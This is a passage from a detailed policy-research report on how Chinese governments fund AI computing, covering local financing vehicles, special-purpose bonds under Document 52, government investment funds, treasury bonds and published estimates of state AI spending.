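They can still make a difference to a single center. In the token factory example, a 20 percent refund on every sale would cost the city 54 million yuan a year. If the city owns the factory, that money comes back to the city's company as ordinary sales revenue. A direct subsidy of 54 million would count against the company when regulators checked its dependence on the government, but the same sum paid through customers probably wouldn't.

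Some cities also support the supply side. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, set up a 2 billion yuan industry fund and had paid out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. Hohhot has a 3 billion yuan fund for computing, AI and data.

### A large source of AI money or a small one?

The argument that local financing vehicles are a large unseen source of AI money is based on their size. In 2025 they spent 4.25 trillion yuan more on investments than they received from them, according to Luo and Fang. If 1 percent of that went to computing, it would be about 43 billion yuan, as much as China Mobile and China Telecom together spent on computing that year. Five percent would be more than 200 billion. Neither share would stand out in the vehicles' combined accounts, which don't list computing separately from other investments.

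No published figure shows that the share is anywhere near 5 percent, though, and much of the evidence suggests that vehicles have little money for new ventures:

- As noted earlier, about 80 percent of their recent bond money went to old debt.
- Their net investment has fallen for three years in a row.
- Their profits fell by 22.7 percent in 2025, and without government subsidies they would have made a loss in each of the past four years.
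- The median vehicle has cash for only 35 percent of the debt due within a year.

Qingdao was among the cities with the most financing vehicles late in paying their commercial bills in 2025. At the same time, the city was subsidizing computing and expanding its data centers.

There is much less reason to expect computing to replace land income. Caixin's commentary *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) calls the idea a mirage, because AI creates jobs and supports consumption in a very different way from property and is harder to sustain financially. Qingdao's data centers, excluding supercomputing, earned 2.1 billion yuan in 2025. A hundred cities with the same revenue would earn 210 billion yuan, less than 4 percent of what government-managed funds took in that year, mostly from land. Even that total overstates what local governments could collect, because the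 revenue goes to data center operators, who have to pay for power and equipment first.

Qingdao's racks are 76 percent full, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) disputes the common view that Chinese data centers mostly stand idle. It counts more than 24 gigawatts of capacity across the country and notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. A full data center can be reasonably profitable for its owner but still add very little to the finances of a city that used to depend on land sales.

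For the vehicles as a group, the figures support the skeptics. Most of their new bonds refinance old debt, and computing is a small part of their business. Their spending on computing could still matter, because tens of billions of yuan a year would be a large sum for AI even if it were negligible in the vehicles' accounts. That money is more likely to come from companies in rich provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu, which can still borrow, than from the most indebted ones.

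## Since December 2024: government bonds pay for computing and technology funds

Local governments in richer provinces can also pay for technology with official bonds, which produce far more public documents than a company's bank loans do. On December 25, 2024, the State Council published new rules, usually called Document 52, for special-purpose bonds. The rules expanded what the bonds can fund and let ten provincial-level regions approve their own projects. Cheng (2025) describes this as the largest change to the bonds in a decade in *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System*.

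The central government has also been borrowing more, selling ultra-long special treasury bonds every year since 2024. Some of the money has gone to AI projects. In June 2026, news reports described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers.

### What Document 52 changed

| Subject | Earlier rule | Rule since Document 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible projects | Only fields on a permitted list | Any field that is not on a forbidden list |
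| Bond money as project capital | Up to 25 percent of a province's project bonds | Up to 30 percent, and in more fields |
| Approval | The province, then two central agencies | In selected regions, the province alone |
| Repayment | Project income and related fund revenue | Also subsidies and income from other bond projects |

The list of projects that special bonds cannot fund includes government offices, vanity projects and theme parks, according to Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024). It also includes some commercial developments and projects that earn nothing. Previously, a project could get money only if its field was on a permitted list, as Zhang explains in *Negative list steers special bonds to crucial projects* (2024).

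The change mattered more for spending that was not on the old list, above all investment funds, than for computing centers. The center in Xuchang, for example, had already received bond money under the old rules. Reviewers used to check whether a project really belonged to a permitted field, and now they only have to check that it isn't forbidden. Local governments still publish a field for each project, but officials have less reason to make sure it is accurate.

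**Project capital** is the part of a project's cost that the sponsor must supply before banks will lend the rest. Document 52 lets bond money serve as capital for infrastructure in emerging industries such as information technology, new materials and biomanufacturing. Suppose a data center costs 1 billion yuan and the sponsor must supply 20 percent. A special bond can now provide that 200 million, and a bank lends the other 800 million. The bond tables then show only a fifth of the cost, and the rest is in the company's accounts.

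The higher cap may not make much difference by itself. Provinces used less than 10 percent of their project bond money as capital each year from 2020 to 2024, according to estimates by Yuekai Securities in Caixin's *China’s Rising Local Government Bond Risks Spur Policy Changes* (2025).

**Self-approval** lets some regions approve special-bond projects without consent from the finance ministry or the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning agency. Getting that consent took one to two months on average. Chen's *China Grants 10 Provincial-Level Regions Right to Approve Special Bonds* lists the first regions that no longer need it: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Shandong, Sichuan, Zhejiang, Fujian, Hunan and Anhui, along with Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province.

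In April 2026 the two agencies added Chongqing, Hebei, Hubei and Jiangxi to the fast-track bond pilot. Under the pilot, a project that passes local review can go straight to a bond sale, while the province files its papers with both agencies at the same time (Caixin's *China Expands Fast-Track Bond Pilot for Local Governments*, 2026). The central agencies can therefore no longer veto a project before the sale.

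The 14 provincial-level regions this covers sold 83 percent of new special bonds between January 1 and June 20, 2026, according to *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望*, a study for the rating agency Dagong (Cao 2026).

The pilot sped up borrowing. In the first three quarters of 2025, the first ten regions sold an average of 94 percent of their yearly bond quotas, 25 percentage points more than other provinces (Wang 2026, *More localities to have say in bond-funded projects*). An official in Shandong's finance department told Wang that the province's review had become stricter. That may be true, but Shandong was assessing its own work, and a province that wants to spend the money has a reason to approve projects. An independent audit comparing pilot regions with others would be much better evidence.

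Document 52 does call for more auditing, along with quarterly project reviews and reserves for repaying the bonds (Chongqing Daily's *优化完善地方政府专项债券管理机制*, 2024).

Outside researchers have lost less than the central agencies. Shanghai can approve its own projects, but the Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau still published a disclosure document with a project annex for its November 2025 bonds. However, readers of such documents can no longer be sure that anyone outside the province checked the forecasts before the sale.

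Under the repayment rule, if a computing center has too few customers, the local government can now repay its bond with a subsidy or with income from another project, such as a car park. Timely repayment is therefore poor evidence that the center has enough customers.

### Bond money for investment funds

Local governments couldn't put special-bond money into equity investment funds until 2025. That year they disclosed 82.5 billion yuan of bonds for this purpose, according to *Chinese Localities Issue Nearly USD12 Billion Special Bonds for Gov't Investment Funds* (Chen, 2025). They had sold 62.5 billion yuan of the bonds by November 24 and planned to sell the rest that month.

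The table combines Chen's report with his earlier *Chinese Local Gov’ts Sell USD7.4 Billion of Special Bonds* (2025) and the Shanghai finance bureau's table of bond spending, *上海市2025年市级地方政府债券资金使用情况表*.

| Place | Amount | Term | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | 10 billion yuan | 30 years | Guangdong Provincial Government Investment Fund |
| Shanghai | 10 billion yuan | 15 and 20 years for the November bonds | Future Industries Fund, 8 billion; Pujiang Chuangyuan Fund, 2 billion |
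| Shenzhen | 6.5 billion yuan | 10 years | The city's investment fund |
| Sichuan | 5 billion yuan | 15 years | Chengdu Venture Capital |
| Anhui | Not given | Not given | Mainly Hefei Venture Capital |

Anhui says it aims to give young technology companies steady, long-term funding. Wu Zhiwu, a researcher at the rating agency CSCI Pengyuan, told Chen that governments like these bonds because they are cheaper than bank loans or insurance money, and because guaranteeing repayment gives the government more freedom to choose investments that suit its policies.

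A special bond for a computing center comes with a budget and often an equipment list, but a fund can't provide either because it hasn't chosen most of its investments when the province sells the bond. If a fund sells a stake after five years and its rules allow it to reinvest, it can also use the proceeds to buy shares in another company without a new bond or budget entry.

The 82.5 billion yuan is therefore a fairly good measure of how much local governments planned to borrow for their funds, but not of how much they spent on AI, because the funds also invest in fields such as biotechnology and some of the money may have stayed in the bank for a long time.

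### Following one bond in Shanghai

On November 28, 2025, Shanghai sold two special bonds whose amounts match its payments to the two funds that month. The larger, a 15-year bond numbered 31 in the city's 2025 series, raised 3 billion yuan, which almost certainly went to the Future Industries Fund.

| Stage | What is public |
|---|---|
| Bond | Amount, term, sale date, AAA rating |
| City budget | The money is in the government-managed funds account |
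| Company receiving the money | Shanghai Guojing Investment Development |
| Fund | Future Industries Fund, under the city's science commission |
| Sub-funds | Their number, total planned investment and general fields |
| Technology companies | Not in the bond documents |

Official documents trace the bond money only as far as the Future Industries Fund. The bond-spending table lists only the fund, the company that receives the money and the supervising department. Documents written before a bond sale also can't list shares that the fund will buy years later.

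The 10 billion yuan fund is a "fund of funds", which mainly invests in other funds. Its general manager said it planned to invest in more than 20 sub-funds in 2025, according to the news report *Shanghai’s Future Industries Fund to Back Over 20 Sub-Funds in Frontier Tech* (Jin, 2025). Their fields were to include AI for scientific research, brain-computer interfaces, synthetic biology and quantum technology.

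City News Service's undated report *Shanghai unveils plans to boost future industries* gives figures for what appears to be the same fund. The fund had approved investments of 2.21 billion yuan in 18 sub-funds, which were to have more than 15 billion yuan in total, so the Shanghai government would supply less than 15 percent of the sub-funds' money. Counting all 15 billion yuan as state spending would be a large overestimate, and counting the full 8 billion yuan of 2025 bonds as already invested would probably also be a large overestimate.

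A researcher who knew the sub-funds' names could search China's company register, which lists many shareholders, to find which companies they bought into. But the register wouldn't show how much of a company's new capital paid for AI chips rather than salaries or laboratory space.

The fund also has to earn enough to cover its borrowing. At 2 percent, about the average rate on Hunan's special bonds in 2025, the 3 billion yuan bond would cost 60 million yuan a year in interest. Over 15 years the city would pay 900 million in interest and 3 billion in principal. Young companies rarely pay dividends, so the city will probably have to cover the early interest from other sources, which Document 52 allows.

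### Computing projects under other names

Shanghai's table for 2025 also includes 6 billion yuan for an "ultra-large-scale information infrastructure project", listed under "industrialization projects". That is more than the 2026 budget of the city's science commission and about 16 times the special-bond money in the Xuchang center. The project's name suggests a data center, as does the Chinese name of the company in charge, Aidixi, which sounds like the English letters IDC, a common abbreviation for "internet data center". Neither name shows how much of the project is for AI.

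The 6 billion yuan may also be only part of the cost. The table doesn't state whether the bond served as project capital, but if it did and the company had to supply 20 percent of the total cost as capital, the whole project could cost 30 billion yuan.

The other three projects in the same field have even less informative names: the "Xin Jinwan" construction project, the "Xin Donghai" capacity upgrade and the "Xin Pujiang" project. Together they have 2.1 billion yuan of special bonds, and Shanghai Guosheng Group, a state investment company, runs all three. It is unclear whether any of them involves AI.

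AI spending can be just as hard to recognize when it is funded by general bonds, the ordinary government bonds that count toward the headline deficit. In 2024 Shanghai used 420 million yuan of these bonds for permanent premises for Pujiang Laboratory, better known as Shanghai AI Laboratory. The project's name doesn't mention AI, but the Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's table for that year lists the Shanghai AI Innovation Center as the organization in charge.

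The city planned another 500 million yuan for the same premises in 2026. Its table of planned bond spending, *上海市2026年市级限额调整地方政府债券资金安排表*, has no column for the organization in charge, so a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss the project. The table lists the project under science and technology, which narrows the search.

Shanghai's budget accounts are less useful than these tables. In 2025 the city received 160.4 billion yuan from special bonds, and the accounts list 135.6 billion of it under land sales (Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau, *关于上海市2025年市级政府性基金预算执行情况的说明*). The table of individual projects lists each of the two investment funds and the information infrastructure project separately.

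### How much goes to computing

Local governments sold just over 10 trillion yuan of bonds of all kinds in the first 11 months of 2025 and used about 62 percent of the money to repay older debt, according to *Most of China's Local Bond Funds Go to Debt Repayment* (Chen, 2025). This included about 1.4 trillion yuan from new special bonds. Governments used that money, nearly a third of all new special bonds, for hidden debt and overdue bills to companies instead of new projects.

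The remaining 3.1 trillion yuan or so of new special bonds went mostly to ordinary construction:

- Municipal and industrial park infrastructure, 27 percent
- Transport, 17 percent
- Land reserves, 17 percent
- Affordable housing, 12 percent
- Social programs, 11 percent

That leaves about 16 percent, or 500 billion yuan, for everything else. Investment funds received just over 80 billion yuan, or nearly 3 percent of the project money.

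By November 30, 2026, local governments had sold almost 10.4 trillion yuan of bonds that year and used more than 60 percent of the money to repay debt (Yicai's *China’s Local Gov’t Bond Sales Top Last Year’s Total*, 2026).

Cao's figures for new special bonds are more detailed and include a separate category for new infrastructure. They cover January 1 to June 20, 2026, and leave out refinancing bonds.

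| Category | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal and industrial park infrastructure | 514.5 | 30.8% |
| Transport | 373.7 | 22.3% |
| Public services | 244.5 | 14.6% |
| Other | 239.0 | 14.3% |
| Land reserves | 151.8 | 9.1% |
| Shantytown redevelopment | 54.0 | 3.2% |
| Farming, forestry and water | 34.3 | 2.0% |
| "Special new" bonds | 22.8 | 1.4% |
| Energy | 10.4 | 0.6% |
| Environmental protection | 8.5 | 0.5% |
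| New infrastructure | 7.9 | 0.5% |
| Older housing, tourism, cold storage and rural development | 10.9 | 0.7% |

New infrastructure received less than 8 billion yuan, or half a percent of the total. Not all of that is for computing, because the category also covers 5G networks and other digital projects. Taken at face value, the figure would mean that special bonds are a minor source of money for AI.

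Cao's figure for new infrastructure is probably too low. Cao doesn't define the categories, and a data center in a technology park could easily count as park infrastructure. Investment funds have no separate category, so they are presumably under "other", which is 30 times as large as new infrastructure. "Special new" usually refers to bonds that provinces sell without project papers to deal with old debt and unpaid bills. The label given to a single large project can noticeably change the total. Shanghai's information infrastructure project received 6 billion yuan in June 2025 alone, three-quarters of what Cao counts as new infrastructure nationwide for almost half of 2026.

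Analysts also classify the same bonds differently. Chen (2026), in *Chinese Localities Sell Record USD576 Billion of Bonds in First Four Months*, reports that 7 percent of new special bonds went to farming, forestry and water from January to April, which is about 93 billion yuan. Cao's figure is 34 billion yuan for a period almost two months longer. Since counts can differ this much, small differences in the figures for computing mean very little.

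Zhong Ninghua, an economist at Tongji University, told Chen that support for computing centers and 5G base stations was increasing, but gave no amount. The claim is plausible, but to check it, a researcher would have to go through each province's project tables, as in the Shanghai example, and read the implementation plans for the largest technology projects.

### Central bonds for national projects

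The central government's ultra-long special treasury bonds raised 1 trillion yuan in 2024 and 1.3 trillion in each of the next two years. It finished selling the 2026 bonds on October 16. Yicai's *China Finishes Issuing USD194.4 Billion of Ultra-Long Special Treasury Bonds for 2026* (2026) gives this breakdown of the money:

| Purpose in 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Major national strategies and security in key areas | 800 |
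| Subsidies for trading in cars, appliances and other goods | 250 |
| Equipment upgrades | 200 |
| Other measures to support domestic demand | 50 |

AI projects are most likely to be in the first group, which covers 1,417 major projects. Some of these are for scientific and technological innovation, but others are for water pipes, river restoration and universities. The equipment program might also pay for some computers, since it supports more than 11,000 projects in 22 sectors.

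In April 2026 the NDRC allocated 216.8 billion yuan in bond money to a second batch of 336 projects in areas including AI, underground pipes, transport along the Yangtze, farmland and higher education (Xinhua's *China allocates second batch of ultra-long special treasury bonds for key projects*, 2026). It gave no separate amount for AI. The average project received about 645 million yuan, which could pay for a center the size of Xuchang's. But the average is a poor guide to spending on AI projects, because a national computing cluster and a city's drains can cost very different amounts.

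Most of the money raised by the central government's ultra-long bonds passes through local accounts, including 1.07 trillion yuan of the 2025 proceeds. In 2025 Shanghai spent slightly more from its government-managed funds than it had budgeted, mainly because the central government had sent it extra money from these bonds. That money does not appear in figures for Shanghai's own borrowing.

Treasury bonds also come with less project information than local special bonds. Buyers rely on the central government for repayment, so they don't need a coverage ratio or forecast for each project. If Beijing had paid for the Xuchang center with treasury bonds, the bond documents wouldn't have included its server list.

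### The reported 2 trillion yuan plan

*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, June 9, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources familiar with the matter, about a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on AI data centers over five years. Government debt would supply part of the money. The NDRC was leading the work. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centers and connect them into one national network by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips.

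Government agencies were still drafting the plan at that stage, as The Business Times' *China prepares 2 trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026) also reported the same day.

Beijing does not appear to have announced adopting the plan. In late September, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) described the national network in detail, including its eight hubs, ten computing clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply. The article traces the network's official status to a top-level decision in April, two months before the reports of the draft, but doesn't mention 2 trillion yuan or a five-year spending program. This is only weak evidence that the plan has stalled, because officials could approve it without publishing it or pay for it through several existing programs.

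If the government spread the money evenly, the plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year. That is about one and a half times the three telecom operators' total planned capital spending for 2026, including phone networks, and more than five times what they plan to spend on computing. The operators couldn't cover this from their current budgets, so they would have to borrow heavily or get money from the government, banks or other investors.

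The ultra-long bonds could cover part of the plan, but 400 billion yuan is half of what Beijing set aside for major national projects in 2026. Funding the whole plan with them would require selling far more bonds or cutting other projects drastically. Analysts would probably notice either change, even if the ministry never published a figure for AI.

Whether central funding would make AI spending easier to see depends mainly on how Beijing recorded it. Beijing could sell bonds only for data centers and report the amount separately, as it did with the 500 billion yuan it borrowed in 2025 to strengthen state banks. The total would be much clearer than anything in the local accounts. If it put the data centers among the 1,417 major projects instead, outsiders might learn only that AI was one of the areas receiving money.

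Even a published total could be hard to combine with the state telecom groups' capital spending, because the two could overlap. Suppose the central government gave China Mobile's unlisted parent 50 billion yuan of new capital and the parent passed it to the listed company, which spent it on servers. The budget would record a capital injection and the listed company would report capital spending, so adding the two would count the same 50 billion yuan twice.

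## Estimates of state technology and AI spending, 2019 to 2026

Researchers have estimated Chinese state spending on technology themselves because the government publishes no total for AI. Their estimates differ in scope, from about $2 billion a year for AI research to nearly 5 percent of GDP for industrial policy as a whole. The older estimates predate the boom in large AI models, so they are a poor guide to current spending, but their methods are still useful.

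### Public AI research in 2018

In 2018 US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often treated the $70 billion as government research spending, though she hadn't said it was.

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared such claims with the finance ministry's accounts. In 2018 Chinese governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology, including 64.9 billion on basic research and 371.8 billion on applied research and development.

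The ministry doesn't divide research spending by technology, so Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share from two grant programs with public project descriptions. They used the National Natural Science Foundation for basic research. A keyword search found 1,268 AI grants, worth 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money for the year. AI accounted for 1.2 percent of the foundation's main program, according to its own statistics. They therefore assumed that AI received 1 to 3 percent of basic research spending.

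For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 of these mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks, while 85 met a looser test that also accepted robotics and "smart" systems. The calls gave no amounts for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that those within a program received equal shares. They estimated that AI received 3 to 10 percent of the funding.

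Acharya and Arnold had much less information about military spending. The ministry had not assigned 308.8 billion yuan of the science total to any listed category, and earlier researchers had suspected that some of this was defense money. For their upper estimate, Acharya and Arnold treated all of it as military and assumed that 60 percent went to research, with at most 10 percent of that research money going to AI.

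| Type of AI research | Estimate for 2018 |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.65 to 2 billion yuan |
| Applied research and development | 11 to 37 billion yuan |
| Military | 1.8 to 19 billion yuan |
| Total | 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan ($2.0 to 8.4 billion) |

Acharya and Arnold had very low certainty in the total, and the military part is especially weak. The categories they name don't include two sections of the official code list, major science projects and "other" science spending. Some of the unassigned 308.8 billion yuan may therefore have been ordinary civilian spending.

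The estimate makes spending of tens of billions of dollars in 2018 look very unlikely, at least for research funded under the science and technology budget line. It excludes research that universities funded from their general education budgets and most of the computing and company investment described in earlier sections.

If AI still received 1.6 to 6.9 percent of the science and technology line, it would have received about 20 to 83 billion yuan in 2025. The actual figure is probably higher, because AI's share of research has almost certainly grown.

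### Military contracts in 2020

Two years later, another CSET paper, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), estimated military AI spending from purchases. It drew on a set of 66,207 procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020.

The notices included 18,354 public equipment contracts. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, including some that matched "learning" but were for military education. The other 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public contracts.

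The researchers then applied that share to the PLA's whole equipment budget:

**1.9 percent × $86 billion = about $1.6 billion a year**

The $86 billion is itself an estimate, based on the assumption that equipment received 41 percent of the official military budget in 2021, as it did in 2017, the last year with detailed figures.

CSET calls the result a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and research spending is mostly missing. The PLA and the companies had indeed classified about a quarter of the notices. But the 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, not their value. The 205 AI contracts with published prices averaged $240,000. At that average, all 343 AI contracts would cost about $82 million, a twentieth of the estimate. If AI contracts are usually smaller than other equipment contracts, the true figure for equipment could be below CSET's floor.

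The researchers compared their $1.6 billion with Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate of $2.7 billion for military AI research and concluded that the PLA was spending in the low billions of dollars. That is plausible, but the two figures don't confirm each other, because the first is for equipment and the second is mostly for research. Both could be right, in which case the total would be closer to their sum.

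### Industrial policy and its subsidies

*Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimates that China spent at least 1.71 trillion yuan on industrial policy of all kinds in 2019, or 1.73 percent of GDP. It defines industrial policy spending as state support that moves resources toward chosen companies or industries. China's spending as a share of GDP was more than twice that of South Korea, which ranked second among the eight economies compared.

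The estimate counts the benefit to the company, not the full amount of a loan or investment. For example, if a state-owned company borrows 100 million yuan from a bank at half a percentage point less than a private company would pay, the subsidy is 500,000 yuan a year. Measured this way, cheap credit was the largest form of support in 2019, at 509 billion yuan.

The subsidy from state investment funds was harder to estimate. DiPippo and colleagues calculated that the funds had raised an average of around 700 billion yuan a year over three years. They assumed that the funds paid 10 percent too much for their shares, so they counted only 70 billion yuan a year as a subsidy. They had little evidence for the 10 percent figure, but used it for every country in the study.

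State-owned companies owed their suppliers and other business partners over 7 trillion yuan more in unpaid bills than they were owed, which works like an interest-free loan. At ordinary bank rates, the interest would have been 430 billion yuan a year. DiPippo and colleagues counted only the difference between what state-owned and private companies pay to borrow, which made the subsidy 38 billion yuan.

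These choices were deliberately cautious. The study also leaves out all government purchasing and direct subsidies to unlisted private companies. Kennedy later changed some of the assumptions and got about 4.9 percent of GDP, or $700 billion, according to The Wire China. That is nearly three times the original figure.

*Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), also gives a higher figure than *Red Ink*. It uses the accounts of listed companies and the land registry to estimate that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favored industries cost about 4 percent of GDP a year, with tax benefits making up a growing share. The paper estimates that industrial policies reduce China's productivity by about 1.2 percent, because labor and capital go to less productive uses.

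Land and credit probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. DiPippo and colleagues valued the subsidy from cheap land at 0.21 percent of GDP in 2019. Earlier IMF work found more than 1 percent for 2010 to 2015, although the subsidy was falling. The IMF also put state-owned companies' borrowing advantage at about twice DiPippo and colleagues' estimate.

Four percent of GDP would have been about 5.6 trillion yuan in 2025, roughly the size of the headline deficit. Much of this is tax that the government doesn't collect, or loans and land priced below the market rate. The government pays out less than half of it in cash.

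Neither study gives a figure for AI. In DiPippo and colleagues' data, software and technology hardware companies received some of the largest subsidies relative to their profits, but those industries also make many products other than AI, such as payroll programs and phone parts. Multiplying 4 percent of GDP by a guess at AI's share of the economy would produce an estimate with almost no evidence behind it.

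### Government funds and the companies they buy into

Government investment funds account for some of the largest figures for Chinese state technology spending, partly because writers often quote fundraising targets as if the funds had already spent the money. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Acharya and Arnold worked out how much of a target might reach AI companies in one year:

| Step | Amount |
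|---|---|
| Announced targets of 48 funds that might invest in AI | $628 billion |
| Money raised by late 2018, at most a third | $209 billion |
| Money invested in 2018, at most a fifth of that | About $40 billion |
| Part invested in AI businesses | $2 to 8 billion |

They considered these assumptions generous, but even $8 billion is little more than 1 percent of the announced targets. DiPippo and colleagues report that two years later, at the end of 2020, all such funds had raised 5.65 trillion yuan against targets of 11.5 trillion. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the capital committed over the past two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan.

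A larger study, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), traced government investment to individual companies by combining two commercial investment databases with registration records for 80 million Chinese businesses. It identified 1,863 government funds with a total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Because 73 percent of the money went through other funds first, the study traced it through up to four layers of funds until it reached a company that sold goods or services.

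They found that government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If all of this was invested in the last nine years of that period, it would average about $20 billion a year, far above Acharya and Arnold's estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion for 2018.

Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of an AI company. Beraja and colleagues searched registered business descriptions for terms including "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found about 1.4 million companies. A maker of factory robots would count in full, and so would a company that listed AI as one of many activities.

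Their definition seems very broad. State and private investors together put only 91.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) of equity into Chinese information technology in 2024, according to a Tsinghua University figure reported in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). The Tsinghua category may leave out some chip and robot makers, so the comparison isn't exact.

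Under a broad definition of AI, AI companies received 23 percent of government funds' investment, only slightly more than their 21 percent share of private funds' investment. Among AI companies with both kinds of investor, government funds invested first in about 71 percent of cases.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a typical fund's capital comes from the government. Acharya and Arnold describe a small public contribution meant to attract much more from other investors, including state-owned companies. Beraja and colleagues write that the government usually supplies most of the capital and that the other investors are often state-owned companies and banks. The government's share varies from fund to fund, so applying a single share to the whole country could produce a large error.

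### What companies plan to spend on AI

The most recent estimates are based on spending by the companies that buy the chips and build the data centers. China Banking News reported that in 2025 a team led by Zhang Yu at Renmin University expected large technology companies and the three state telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI that year, 180 billion more than in 2024.

In September 2026 Rhodium Group surveyed 13 companies:

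- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the three state telecom operators
- the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- four independent data center companies

Using company guidance, Rhodium projected that AI investment would grow by 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan. That implies about 460 billion yuan in 2025, close to the Renmin team's forecast. Rhodium expected investment to grow another 39 percent in 2027, which would bring the total to about 1.3 trillion yuan.

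Plans can change, especially when companies can't get enough chips. It's also slightly unclear what the total covers. Rhodium names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the largest contributor to growth in 2026, but ByteDance isn't one of the 13 companies in the survey. City-owned computing centers aren't in the survey either.

Rhodium found that the companies pay for AI mainly with cash from their other businesses, new equity and bank loans. Unlike large American technology companies, they had not yet turned to the bond market. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after capital spending in 2025, but a shortfall of 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Further growth will therefore depend more on banks and investors, many of them state-owned.

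### Why the results differ

| Study | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold | Public AI research | 2018 | $2.0 to 8.4 billion |
| CSET | Military AI equipment | 2020 contracts | More than $1.6 billion a year |
| DiPippo and colleagues | Value of industrial subsidies | 2019 | At least $248 billion |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Cost of support for favored industries | Per year | About 4 percent of GDP |
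| Beraja and colleagues | Government fund investment in AI companies | 2000 to 2023, total | $184 billion |
| Rhodium Group | AI investment by large companies | 2026 forecast | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) |

**Planned and actual spending** can be very different. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) warned in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* that Chinese governments had announced large sums for AI, but that it was unclear how much they were spending, or on what. Plans are much less likely to differ from actual spending in the ordinary budget than in investment funds. Chinese governments budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025 and spent 1.21 trillion, or 97 percent of the plan.

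Estimates of state support can reasonably use either gross investment, which is the money a company receives from the state, or subsidy value, which is the amount the state gives away, but the two can differ by a factor of ten or more. If a state fund buys a 1 billion yuan stake in an AI company, Beraja and colleagues count 1 billion yuan, while DiPippo and colleagues count 100 million.

**Totals and yearly amounts** are also easy to confuse. At the end of 2024, small and medium-sized technology companies owed Chinese banks 3.27 trillion yuan, about 570 billion more than a year earlier. Only the increase is comparable with a year's investment, and it covers all kinds of technology, not just AI.

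Double counting is the most serious problem in adding the studies together. Suppose a province sells a 100 million yuan bond and puts the money into its investment fund. The fund puts it into a smaller fund, and other investors add 400 million. The smaller fund then buys a 50 million yuan stake in an AI company, which spends 30 million of that on servers.

| Record | Amount shown | Province's part |
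|---|---|---|
| Bond sale | 100 million yuan | 100 million |
| Capital of the provincial fund | 100 million | 100 million |
| Capital of the smaller fund | 500 million | 100 million |
| Stake in the AI company | 50 million | 10 million |
| Servers | 30 million | 6 million |

The amounts shown add up to 780 million yuan, but the province has contributed only 100 million, of which only 6 million has paid for AI hardware. If the other investors are state-owned companies, the state's share of the server spending would be the full 30 million. An analyst has to use one row consistently. The bond sale best measures what the state has committed, and the server spending best measures computing power.

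A similar problem arises with listed companies' accounts, which include research grants and tax breaks that also appear in international research statistics. To avoid counting these twice, DiPippo and colleagues subtracted government research funding from direct subsidies, and subtracted large companies' estimated share of research tax breaks from other tax support.

### An upper limit from special-purpose bonds

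Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much special-purpose bond money could go to AI computing in 2026. The quota for new special-purpose bonds is 4.4 trillion yuan. Cao lists the main uses as major projects, replacing hidden debt and paying overdue bills owed to companies.

In 2025, about 1.4 trillion yuan of the new bonds went to debt and overdue bills. If the same amount does in 2026, about 3.0 trillion of that year's 4.4 trillion yuan quota will be left for projects. The 2 trillion yuan of bonds for replacing hidden debt in 2026 is separate from the quota, so it doesn't reduce the amount left for projects.

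Of the new special bonds sold by June 20, 0.47 percent went to "new infrastructure", the category most likely to include data centers. If that share holds for the whole year, and if all of the money in the category pays for AI computing, the upper limit is:

**3.0 trillion × 0.47 percent = about 14 billion yuan**

That is about a fifth of what the three telecom operators plan to spend on computing in 2026. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

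| Assumption | AI computing |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 14 billion yuan |
| Debt takes only the planned 800 billion, and overdue bills take nothing | 17 billion |
| The whole 4.4 trillion goes to projects | 21 billion |
| Half of new infrastructure is 5G and other digital projects | 7 billion |
| Only 2 percent of new infrastructure is AI servers, as in Xuchang | 0.3 billion |
| A tenth of the "other" category is also AI computing | 57 billion |
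| A twentieth of municipal and park infrastructure is too | 103 billion |

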